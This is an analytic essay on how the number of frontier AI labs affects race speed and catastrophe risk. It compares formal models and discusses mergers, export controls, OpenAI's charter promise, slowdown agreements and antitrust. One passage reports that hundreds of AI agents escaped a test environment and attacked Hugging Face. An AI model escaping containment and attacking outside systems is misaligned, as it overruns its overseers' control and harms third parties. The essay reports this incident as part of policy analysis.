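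The argument for such a clause is that a safeguard achieves less once a rival has released a similar system without it. If the rival's system already creates a 50% chance of a disaster, a lab whose own release would cause the same disaster 10% of the time raises the total only to 55%. But if three such labs release their systems on this reasoning and the risks are independent, the total rises to 64%. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this if the company applies it to the labs' combined effect. The promise to stay more protective than the rival also limits how far standards can fall, though that limit would be low if the newcomer were very careless.

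Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the February 2026 version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Mowshowitz read its October stock-market filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does, which suggests that its stance had not softened since February.

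Under a rule like this, a newcomer can change a leading lab's behaviour just by coming close enough to remove its lead. No lab had much of a lead in the index scores of July 2026, and having more strong labs makes it less likely that any lab will have one.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes two ways to measure a lab's lead. One is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, and the other is how long the leader could stop and still remain ahead. If the follower is where the leader was six months ago but now moves twice as fast as the leader did then, the leader can stop for only three months. A follower that learns from the leader may move this fast, although it will have less to copy as it catches up. A lab that paused for six months because it was six months ahead could lose its lead halfway through.

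Labs may also misjudge their lead because they can't see their rivals' unreleased models. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that see each other's new capabilities only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes it more attractive to break an agreement to go slowly. It would also make a cautious lab less sure that it could pause without falling behind.

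If one lab does slow down, the others may not follow. In Gan's model, every lab that survives the race has a business of some value, and the winner receives an additional prize. When one of several equal labs slows slightly, its rivals slow too only if the prize is large enough compared with the value of each lab's business. Any prize is enough with two labs, but the prize must be more than three times the value of the business with three labs, and more than eight times with four. If the prize is smaller, the rivals speed up.

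## Does adding a lab make the AI race faster or more dangerous?

In a patent race where each firm's luck is independent, an extra firm brings the first discovery sooner. Models of the AI race add the possibility that someone causes a disaster, and their results differ on whether an extra lab makes the race faster, more dangerous, or neither. Much of the difference comes from whether a model assumes that the new lab brings its own chips or takes them from the others, and whether the lab creates danger of its own or only puts more pressure on its rivals.

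### When only the winner can cause a disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early and simple model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. The other teams' safety levels don't affect this risk because those teams never finish building their AIs.

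The maximum μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 1, dropping all precautions gives a team as much advantage as the capability gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams. If μ is 4, the advantage is a quarter of that gap.

A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

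Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own, so all n teams choose the same safety level s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning instead of a rival is worth s·e, so the team gains s·e·d/μ. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and those victories are now more dangerous, which costs it d/n. The gain equals the cost when

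s = μ/(en).

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. Once en exceeds μ, each new team raises the probability. As the field grows, a team gains as much from cutting corners as before but risks less by doing so, because it is less likely to win and so less likely to cause the disaster itself.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team wins and takes only as much risk as it needs to stop the runner-up from overtaking it. With more teams, the gap between the top two is smaller on average, so the strongest takes more risk.

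The answer is less clear when each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability x then chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. With more teams, each takes more risk at any given capability, but the winner is more likely to be a strong team, and strong teams take less risk than weak ones. The next table gives the probability of disaster when enmity is 0.5.

| Teams | μ = 1, nobody knows any capability | μ = 1, each knows its own | μ = 1, all are public | μ = 4, each knows its own | μ = 4, all are public |
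|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% | 3.1% | 17% |
| 4 | 50% | 68% | 61% | 3.1% | 22% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% | 4.0% | 27% |

Armstrong and colleagues note that extra teams can reduce the danger when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. But under their formula, with μ at 4, the danger falls as a third and fourth team join and rises again with the fifth. Adding enough teams always makes disaster likely.

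*To regulate or not* (2019) also describes a race in which a team's potential loss shrinks as the field grows. In each round, teams share a fixed market benefit in proportion to their speed. Unsafe teams move faster, but customers may find out that a team is unsafe, in which case it earns nothing that round.

Suppose unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, and one team switches to it while the others stay safe. With two teams, the switch raises that team's market share from 50% to 60%, a gain of one fifth. With five, its share rises from 20% to 27%, a gain of more than a third. To make the switch unprofitable in a single round, the chance of being caught must be at least 17% with two teams, 22% with three and 27% with five. A regulator that relied on inspections would therefore need to inspect more often as teams joined.

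### When labs divide a fixed pool of resources

Unlike these two models, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives firms a budget. They divide it between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. The industry's total resources are fixed, so more firms means smaller ones. Its main result is that a more fragmented industry puts a larger share of those resources into speed, which makes AGI arrive sooner and makes it more dangerous.

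In the model, the expected value of reaching AGI first also turns from positive to negative when the number of firms passes a critical level, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026), an article from the University of Chicago's policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the industry has one unit of resources, divided equally among the firms. A firm's chance of building AI first is its share of all spending on speed. If it spends y on safety, its AI is safe with probability √y. A safe AI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, and an unsafe one costs every firm 100.

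In equilibrium, n firms each put n − 1 dollars into speed for every n dollars they put into safety.

| Firms | Share of resources spent on speed | Chance that the first AI causes disaster | Expected value of arriving first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 42% | +15 |
| 3 | 40% | 55% | −11 |
| 4 | 43% | 62% | −24 |
| 5 | 44% | 67% | −33 |

With three firms, the firm that arrives first loses on average, but a firm that stops racing loses more. A firm that spends nothing on speed while the other two carry on loses 55 on average. If it races, it loses 40 on average, because it has a one-in-three chance of arriving first and possibly collecting the prize.

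About four fifths of the extra danger from the third firm comes from dividing the safety budget among more firms, and a fifth from the shift towards speed. This assumes that no firm benefits from another's safety research. If firms published their safety findings, splitting the industry would do less harm.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes the race more or less dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because firms can then do more safety work as well as move faster.

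*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar trap that can arise with only two firms. In what it calls the "suicide region", firms invest and deploy as fast as possible despite an expected loss. The number of firms that triggers the trap in any model depends on the size of the prize and the danger.

### When the new lab brings its own chips

In Gan's model of the takeoff period, a new lab brings as much computing power as each existing lab has and takes none from them. The labs' safety knowledge grows with time, so a slower lab reaches each level of capability better prepared. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, H, which adds up the risk in every month and gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H). The "value of a month", V, is how much a month's delay reduces H. In the main version of the model, V rises as labs put more computing power into research.

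When N labs run at the same speed, each causes 1/N of the industry's hazard. If one lab alone waits a month, the hazard therefore falls by only V/N. The wait has two costs for that lab:

- The lab collects its winnings a month later, which costs it r, the monthly discount rate.
- The lab is less likely to win the prize for commercial leadership, which costs it κ(N − 1)π/N.

In the second cost, κ measures how much a head start helps. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by e^κ, about 1.08 in Gan's calibration. The parameter π is the prize's share of everything the labs would own if they survived. The rest is the value of the businesses they would keep whoever wins.

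A lab speeds up until the benefit of waiting, V/N, equals the sum of the two costs. Multiplying both sides by N gives

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

A month of delay is worthwhile to a lab only if the benefit exceeds the right-hand side. The first term grows with N because each lab takes into account a smaller share of the hazard it causes. The second term also grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from. As N rises, π falls because more labs have businesses to keep, but N − 1 rises faster.

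The next table gives the results with a discount rate of 0.25% a month and a prize worth three times the value of one lab's business.

| Labs | Nr | κ(N − 1)π | Hurdle, per month | Computing power spent on research | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
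| 5 | 1.25% | 11.3% | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The third lab adds 22 percentage points to the risk and the fourth adds six. The fifth adds nothing, because the labs already put everything except the fixed 5% for safety into research. A lone lab would face a hurdle of only r, the same as labs bound by a common rule, so it would take 69 months and run a 6% risk. The first rival therefore makes the largest difference.

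Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies from a hypothetical worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes the prize's share of the total, then chooses κ so that three labs spend half their computing power on research. The row for three labs therefore repeats the inputs, and only the other rows are results.

The results are also sensitive to κ. If κ were half as large, three labs would spend 8% on research and run a 49% risk, which is close to the result for two labs. If it were twice as large, three labs would go to the cap. So misestimating how much a head start helps could matter as much as miscounting the labs by one.

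The 95% figure is the least realistic. The labs in Gan's model gain nothing from serving customers during the takeoff period, so only the reserve for safety limits their research. Labs that need revenue to pay for their chips would stay well below that figure.

### When each lab adds its own danger

The main version of Gan's model assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs, so when a fourth lab joins three, each lab's hazard falls by a quarter. This isolates the effect of entry on incentives, but in reality a new lab doesn't make the existing labs' models safer.

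Gan also solves a version in which each lab's hazard stays fixed at the level it has when there are three labs. Every lab then counts a third of the hazard from its own speed, however many rivals it has. If the prize is worth Π and each lab's own business is worth B, the hurdle becomes

3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N) · Π/(Π + NB).

With Gan's numbers, the hurdle is 7.5% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Labs therefore spend the largest share on research when there are three, and the same share when there are five as when there are two.

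Research can fall as labs join because each lab's chance of the prize shrinks, while the business it would lose in a catastrophe doesn't. If each lab's existing business is worth B, its expected gain from the prize falls from 1.5B with two labs to 0.6B with five, so it has less to gain from speed compared with what it could lose.

More labs can still mean more danger even if each one slows down, because their hazards add up. If each lab raced at the same speed, five labs would create two and a half times the cumulative hazard of two. A 50% chance of catastrophe with two labs would become 82% with five. In Gan's calculations, total risk rises with every lab added from one to five, though Gan presents this as a numerical result and not a general theorem.

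### When two rivals are the worst case

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a race in which each player chooses how loosely to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but past an unknown threshold it destroys everyone. Only the most reckless player can cross that threshold first, so the others' choices add no danger. The prize goes to players according to a Tullock rule with power α.

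A player below the highest level of recklessness can loosen its restrictions to that level without adding danger, so in equilibrium all players choose the same level. To find when they stay at that level, let x be the level, N the number of players, and v the value of winning to the player that values it most, measured in units where that player's loss from a catastrophe is 1. Polborn calls this value π, but it is unrelated to Gan's π.

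If the keenest player raises its recklessness by 1%, its chance of winning rises by α(N − 1)/N² percent of certainty, and it gains that fraction of v. A catastrophe would cost it 1 plus the v/N it could expect from the contest. Let ε(x) be the percentage by which the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls when recklessness rises by 1%. The player has no reason to go further if

α · (N − 1)/N² · v/(1 + v/N) ≤ ε(x).

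The left side measures the temptation to be reckless. It simplifies to αv(N − 1)/(N² + Nv), which is αv/(4 + 2v) for two players and 2αv/(9 + 3v) for three. Adding the third player lowers the temptation only if

2(4 + 2v) < 9 + 3v,

which means v < 1. The keenest player must value the prize less than it fears the catastrophe.

When v is below 1, each further player also lowers the temptation, so it is strongest with two players. A player in a crowded field gains little from a small edge, because it still has many others to beat. But its loss in a catastrophe hardly shrinks as the field grows, because it dies no matter how many others die with it.

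The next table gives the probability of catastrophe in the least risky equilibrium when danger rises in proportion to recklessness. The first two results columns use Polborn's example, with a prize of v = 0.1 and a very decisive contest (a power of 30). The last column uses a larger prize, v = 3, and a less decisive contest (a power of 3).

| Players | v = 0.1, Polborn's formula | v = 0.1, allowing for large jumps | v = 3 |
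|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.7% | 41.7% | 47.4% |
| 3 | 39.2% | 40.5% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 35.4% | 39.1% | 49.1% |
| 5 | 32.0% | 38.0% | 47.4% |

The formula accounts only for small increases in recklessness, and the second column of results corrects for this. In a decisive contest with three or more players, a larger jump can be worthwhile because it raises a player's chance of winning from small to large. The players must therefore already be at a more dangerous level before none of them wants to jump. Extra players still reduce the danger, but by much less than the formula suggests.

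Polborn's result also depends on the newcomer valuing the prize no more than the others do. With a power of 3, the risk is 23.1% when two players each value the prize at 0.5. Adding a third who also values it at 0.5 lowers the risk to 22.2%, but adding one who values it at 1 raises it to 33.3%, because the player who values the prize most sets the level of risk for everyone.

The players may not reach the least risky equilibrium. Complete recklessness is also always an equilibrium, because a player gains nothing by holding back if all the others impose no restrictions. Polborn notes that players would avoid this outcome if they moved in turn.

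### What a lab loses in a catastrophe

Polborn also co-wrote the fixed-pool model, in which more firms always mean more danger because each newcomer shrinks the other firms' safety budgets. In Polborn's own model, safety requires no direct spending and all players depend on the same unknown threshold, so a newcomer as reckless as the rest adds no danger.

Even without a shared budget, the answer depends on v, the ratio of the prize to everything else a lab would lose in a catastrophe. Polborn proves that going from N to N + 1 players lowers the temptation only if v is below N² − N − 1. The temptation is strongest with two players when v is below 1, with three when v is between 1 and 5, and with four when v is between 5 and 11.

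Gan's formula with fixed hazard per lab has the same structure as Polborn's, with Π/B in place of v. This ratio is 3 in Gan's calibration, so the hurdle peaks at three labs. Incentives therefore work the same way in both models, but total danger differs because each of Gan's labs adds its own hazard, while Polborn's players share one threshold.

Polborn thinks v is almost certainly below 1. A player with v = 1 would accept an even gamble between winning the prize and causing the catastrophe, and hardly anyone would do so if the catastrophe were human extinction. This argument is persuasive for the people who run a lab, if they believe that extinction is the risk. But a company that cared only about its shareholders would treat extinction like any other event that made its shares worthless. If the shares are worth little without the prize, v is large, and adding labs makes the race more reckless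 until there are quite a lot of them.

In the extreme case, a firm has nothing to lose except its share of the prize. The temptation in Polborn's formula then approaches α(N − 1)/N, which rises with every new player. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two such firms, which advance their technology until they choose to stop for good. The more advanced firm's technology determines the hazard of a disaster, which would end both firms' profits.

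Fudenberg and Koh prove that the firms go no further than the point at which a firm would stop even if it believed its rival was about to stop. Beyond this point, a firm that stops can count on its rival to see this and stop too. In a footnote, Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to more than two firms. Each firm that stops knows that the remaining firms will see it and stop in turn, until a single firm is left and prefers to stop.

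Fudenberg and Koh do not calculate how the bound changes with the number of firms, but it is easy to work out from one of their examples. A firm stops when the hazard exceeds the rate at which further progress raises its profits. In the example, that rate is 0.3 from a better product plus 1 − 1/n from taking customers from rivals, where n is the number of firms.

With a hazard that starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4, a firm without rivals would stop after running a 22% risk of disaster. If firms continued to the bound, the risk would be 78% with two firms, 85% with three and 89% with five. These are upper limits, since firms may stop earlier, and they assume that every firm sees immediately when another stops.

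If firms learn late that a rival has stopped, there can be equilibria in which two firms never stop. Adding labs might make this worse, because each lab would have to wait for news from more rivals, but Fudenberg and Koh and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* both model only two firms, so neither tests this. In the latter model, faster progress on safety, greater danger and more patient firms all make it easier for both firms to hold back together.

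### When labs learn from one another's releases

Another lab's work can put pressure on a lab or endanger it, but a release also reveals whether the technology is safe. The two firms in Choi and colleagues' model may therefore either rush to release or hold back to learn from each other.

When the technology is fairly unlikely to be unsafe, two competitors release it too early. As the danger rises, they hold back too much. When the danger is high enough, neither releases early, which is the same choice they would make if they cooperated.

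Choi and colleagues find that a race to the bottom is more likely when the firms' technologies tend to have the same faults, and when being first brings a larger share of the market. Their model has only two firms, but it suggests that similarity between labs matters.

A third lab that used the same methods as the others would add competition but give them little new information. A lab with a different approach might teach them more, but its failures would also be less likely to coincide with theirs, so the chance that at least one lab fails would be higher.

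### How the answer changes with the assumptions

| Model | What stays fixed when a lab joins | Effect on the labs' behaviour | Effect on danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Range of capabilities; only the winner can cause disaster | Usually less safety | Usually rises; can fall at first if capability matters a lot and teams know only their own |
| *To regulate or not* | Market benefit in each round | Stronger temptation to skip precautions | Inspectors must catch more offenders to deter them |
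| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Industry's total resources | Larger share goes to speed | Rises; above a critical number, firms race for a prize with negative expected value |
| Gan, main version | Industry's hazard at a given speed | Faster, up to the cap on research | 53% with two labs, 75% with three, 81% with four or five |
| Gan, alternative version | Each lab's hazard at a given speed | Fastest with three labs | Rises in every case calculated |
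| Polborn, prize worth less than the loss | One shared danger threshold | Most reckless with two players | Falls with each equally keen player after the second |
| Polborn, prize worth more than the loss | One shared danger threshold | Most reckless with three or more players | Rises, then falls |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Hazard set by the most advanced firm; firms lose only profits | May go further before stopping | Upper limit rises in the example |
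| Choi and colleagues | Always two firms | Release too early or too late | No result for a third firm |

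## Would merging labs or shutting one out slow the AI race?

Governments could change the number of labs in the AI race by merging labs, denying one of them chips, stopping one after an accident or setting up a cautious project of their own. A lab could also slow down or withdraw by choice. Some of these steps would make the remaining labs race harder.

### One American project

In *Should there be just one Western AGI project?*, Davidson and Hadshar consider what would happen if Western countries merged all their AGI projects or shut down all but the leading one. By "Western" they mostly mean American. They think either step would require substantial US government involvement.

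The lottery contest shows why labs might not merge without outside pressure. Suppose five equal labs compete for a prize worth 100, and labs that merge become one contestant, no stronger than any of the others.

| Labs that merge | Contestants left | Total effort | Combined gain before merging | Merged lab's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 75 | 8 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 66.7 | 12 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 2 | 50 | 16 | 25 |
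| 5 | 1 | almost 0 | 20 | almost 100 |

In a race among five labs, two or three would lose by merging, because much of the benefit from weaker competition goes to the labs outside the merger. A merger benefits its members only if at least four labs join.

Merging is more attractive when it saves an entry cost. If taking part costs 4, two of five labs gain by merging, but each of the four remaining contestants then makes a profit of 2.25, and a newcomer could enter and break even. So a merger reduces the number of contestants for long only if something such as a licence or a shortage of chips keeps newcomers out.

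The US government could merge its own labs but not China's. The next table starts with five American labs and one Chinese project, all of which value winning at 100, and then merges the American labs.

| | American effort | Chinese effort | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five American labs | 69.4 | 13.9 | 83.3 |
| One American project, both sides value winning at 100 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| One American project that values winning at 200 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 66.7 |
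| One American project, both sides value winning at 200 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The Chinese project increases its effort after every version of the merger, which fits Davidson and Hadshar's guess that China would speed up. Total effort still falls unless the merger also makes governments value winning more. If both sides came to value it at more than about 167, total effort would be higher than before the merger.

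The best single effort rises in all three cases. A merged project could also pool the labs' chips, giving it 3.5 times as many as OpenAI on Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025. Progress in Gan's model grows with the square root of research computing power, so the merged project would move almost twice as fast as OpenAI if both used the same share of their chips for research.

Davidson and Hadshar point out that bureaucracy and a loss of innovation could cancel this advantage. A commenter on their post adds that the government's single project would probably be run worse than the best of several competing companies. Davidson and Hadshar also note that a faster American project might reduce racing, because a larger lead over China would leave time to slow down later. But if the government had created the project to beat China, pausing it might be politically harder.

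### Power, security and the case for several projects

Davidson and Hadshar tentatively conclude that centralising AI development would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no rival with the expertise and incentive to expose its wrongdoing. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems widely, and it would work more closely with the government. They fear that the project's leaders could secretly build AI systems loyal to themselves and even use them to seize power.

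The government could limit the project's powers, for example by letting private companies adapt its models and sell access to them. But a later government could reverse such rules more easily than it could bring back competitors.

A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help with security, but it would also be a more tempting target. Davidson and Hadshar think the government could protect several projects well enough, but they say their conclusion could change if it could not.

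Their conclusion also depends on their estimate that the chance of doom from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) is below 10%. Someone who accepted the 75% in Gan's baseline would have a much stronger reason to risk concentrating power to slow the race.

Some people argue that rising costs will leave only one project anyway. Davidson and Hadshar reply that a second project can be profitable if revenue is more than double the cost of training. That threshold leaves out what the two projects would spend on competing. In the lottery contest with free entry, which includes that spending, a second contestant can cover its costs only if the prize is at least four times the entry cost.

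### An international project

If China joined too, the contest would end. In a lottery contest for a prize worth 100, two equal projects gain 25 each, while a joint project would have almost 100 to share, so both sides could do better with a deal they trusted.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that even self-interested states should prefer cooperation to racing, partly because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage over the losers. If states believed this, they would value winning less and put less effort into the race, even without a merger.

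Two other proposals stop short of a joint government project. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), contributors argue that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI and propose an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* describes a single American AGI company in which investors around the world could buy shares.

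Wide share ownership would reduce racing only if the owners could influence a rival project. If a Chinese project owned 40% of an equally strong American one, total effort in the lottery contest would fall from 50 to 37.5. One reader objected that the proposal would give AI companies' founders and early investors extra influence, even though they had helped create the danger.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

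A lab can also drop out of the race. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

OpenAI has not publicly withdrawn the promise, and its website still carried the charter in late June 2026. But in April, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for the company without mentioning the promise or saying whether they replaced the charter. The closest passage says that OpenAI expects to need periods of collaboration with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that the company would no longer step aside.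 In June, OpenAI (2026) said that the five principles guide its work, so the promise is still in the charter but probably has little influence.

A different clause, in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. Willison reported that this clause appeared to end in April 2026.

Even if OpenAI kept its promise, withdrawing from the race would reduce total effort, but helping a rival would raise it. In a lottery contest between three equal labs, total effort is 66.7, and it falls to 50 if one withdraws. If that lab also helps one of the others make progress at half the cost, total effort returns to 66.7, and the largest single effort is 44.4, double the 22.2 each lab made when there were three. The race becomes safer only if the stronger project uses its advantage to take more care. This may be why the charter limits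 the promise to safety-conscious projects, but OpenAI would have to judge which rivals qualify.

### Denying chips to a rival

US export controls keep some advanced chips from Chinese labs. The exclusion principle doesn't predict that this will speed up the race, because the principle is about barring the strongest contestant, and the best-supplied labs are all American.

In the earlier example with valuations of 100, 60 and 55, shutting out the second or third contestant did not raise total effort in the all-pay auction. In the lottery contest, total effort falls from 44.6 to 37.5 if the third contestant is shut out, and to 35.5 if the second is.

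Export controls usually raise a rival's costs instead of barring it from the race. In a lottery contest between five equal American labs and one equally strong Chinese lab, the Chinese lab drops out once its progress costs 25% more than theirs. Total effort then falls by only 4%, because the five American labs still compete with one another.

Export controls would slow the race more if the leading American lab's only serious rival were Chinese. Suppose an American and a Chinese project value winning an all-pay auction at 100 and 60, and controls double the Chinese project's costs, which has the same effect as halving its valuation to 30. Total effort falls from 48 to 19.5, and the leader's average effort halves. But if a second American lab values winning at 55, the leader must still compete with it, so the leader slows down much less and total effort falls only to 42.6.

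These calculations leave out what happens to the chips that China can't buy. When chips are scarce, American labs can buy them instead, which would speed up their progress.

The exclusion principle may apply better to a separate contest for Chinese customers. If China closed that market to the leading American labs, several evenly matched Chinese labs could compete harder for it than they would against a dominant foreign rival.

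### Stopping the leader

The exclusion formula applies if a regulator stops a lab that is clearly ahead and the second and third labs are close together. Suppose the leader values winning at 300, or makes progress at a third of the second lab's cost, and the other two labs value winning at 100 and 90.

| | All-pay auction, leader racing | All-pay auction, leader stopped | Lottery contest, leader racing | Lottery contest, leader stopped |
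|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's effort | 50 | – | 59.5 | – |
| Second lab's effort | 16.7 | 45 | 14.9 | 24.9 |
| Third lab's effort | 0 | 40.5 | 7.4 | 22.4 |
| Total effort | 66.7 | 85.5 | 81.8 | 47.4 |

When the leader is shut out, the second and third labs speed up in both models. In the all-pay auction, the leader had discouraged them so much that their extra effort exceeds the effort the leader would have made. In the lottery contest, they were already competing, so their extra effort replaces less than half of the leader's.

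In the all-pay auction, if the leading lab values winning three times as much as the second lab, shutting it out raises total effort only if the third lab values winning at least 76% as much as the second. That example doesn't fit the 2026 race well, because no lab had a clear lead. If the three strongest labs valued winning at 100, 97 and 92, shutting out the first would lower total effort in the auction from 95.5 to 89.6.

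Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* recounts that hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused one kind of training and slowed its wider development, but it was only one of several labs near the front at the time. The formula would become more relevant if one lab automated AI research and pulled far ahead. A regulator that then stopped this lab after an accident might inadvertently start a closer race between the next two.

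### One lab slows down

In Gan's calculations, three labs normally put 50% of their computing power into research and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. The next table shows how much one cautious lab could achieve by slowing down, once the other two respond.

| Research share of the cautious lab | Research share of its rivals | Catastrophe probability | Catastrophe probability if all three slowed as much |
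|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

The first row uses the pace that would be best for the three labs together. If one lab adopts it alone, the industry gets 27% of the risk reduction it would get from a rule binding all three. The lab's rivals then take about 20 months, instead of 18, to reach the end of the takeoff period.

The rivals slow down because each has about a 50% chance of the prize instead of 33%. Each would therefore lose 25% more in a catastrophe, while the gain from another month's lead grows by only about 12%. But the cautious lab's chance of the prize falls to about 1%. By Gan's payoff formula, its expected payoff drops by about a fifth, and its rivals' more than doubles. Each lab would therefore prefer that one of the others become cautious first.

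In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that can credibly commit to moving cautiously may lead its rivals to slow down too. According to UChicago Harris, this can leave every firm better off. In Gan's model, the labs don't all benefit, because a cautious lab gives up almost all of its chance of winning.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes how two firms might both come to pause without an agreement. The leader pauses once its technology is far enough ahead of what is safe. The follower keeps racing until it catches up, and then both wait for safety research. So a rival that speeds up during a pause may still be willing to stop later. While it is behind, it adds no danger, because only the more advanced firm's technology creates a hazard.

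Holding back together benefits the firms only if the danger is high enough. Suppose the hazard is constant, safety research can advance at half the top speed of capabilities, and joint progress at that top speed raises both firms' profits by 20% a year. The firms then do better by holding back together only if going beyond the safe level carries a risk of more than about 10% a year. At intermediate levels of danger, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

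### A cautious public project

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that merging firms or adding a cautious public developer can improve welfare in some environments. According to UChicago Harris, a government project that put safety before speed could provide a safer route to AGI and lead private firms to be more careful. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and giving those that remain more resources.

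The earlier made-up example with a fixed pool of resources shows why a public project might make private firms more careful. With three private firms, the first AI causes disaster 55% of the time. Suppose a public project joins with its own budget and spends three quarters as much on speed as each private firm did before.

If the public project's AI is certain to be safe, the private firms cut their spending on speed by 18%, and the overall chance of disaster falls to 40%. A firm that loses to a safe project misses the prize but avoids a catastrophe, so it has less reason to rush. If the public project's AI is safe only half the time, the private firms speed up by about 4% and the overall risk hardly changes. They slow down only if the public AI is safe more than about 60% of the time, compared with 45% for their own.

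A public project would therefore have to be considerably safer than the private ones for its entry to help much. A government mainly afraid of losing to China might find that safety margin hard to maintain.

### Agreements and antitrust law

Labs could also slow down together without merging. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called on the industry to develop new capabilities more slowly until safety research caught up, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him the same day.

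Contest theory shows why such an agreement would be both attractive and unstable. In a lottery contest for a prize that three equal labs each value at 100, each lab spends 22.2 and gains 11.1. If all three agreed to halve their effort, each would gain 22.2. But a lab that secretly broke the agreement could gain up to 27.9 by spending about 25. The labs would therefore need a way to check on one another. Amodei's first proposed step, giving independent evaluators lasting access inside each company, would help.

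By the same numbers, labs that cared nothing about safety would also profit from agreeing to spend less on research, which is why regulators are suspicious. Holland & Knight warns that courts could see an agreement to slow down as an illegal restriction of output or innovation under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some joint research partial protection.

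AI users in Florida and California have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google over the September statements, accusing them of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down (Law360, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports the claim that this could harm paying subscribers.

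Antitrust officials doubt that labs need an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law allows cooperation on safety and invited labs to bring their concerns to the department, which was reportedly considering new guidance. In 2014, both agencies reassured companies that they could share technical information about cyber threats, but Mondaq notes that this does not settle whether rivals may agree on how fast to develop models or when to release them.

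Commentators were still arguing about this in the autumn. In October, Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) called the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether an agreement to slow new capabilities was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

Gan suggests distinguishing agreements on research speed and safety from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. A law that capped research at every lab would probably need no exemption, because each lab would be obeying the law rather than making a deal with its rivals. Such a law would also solve secret cheating if inspectors could enforce it. But a cap written around the existing leaders could keep newcomers out, which is the danger Ferguson had in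 mind.
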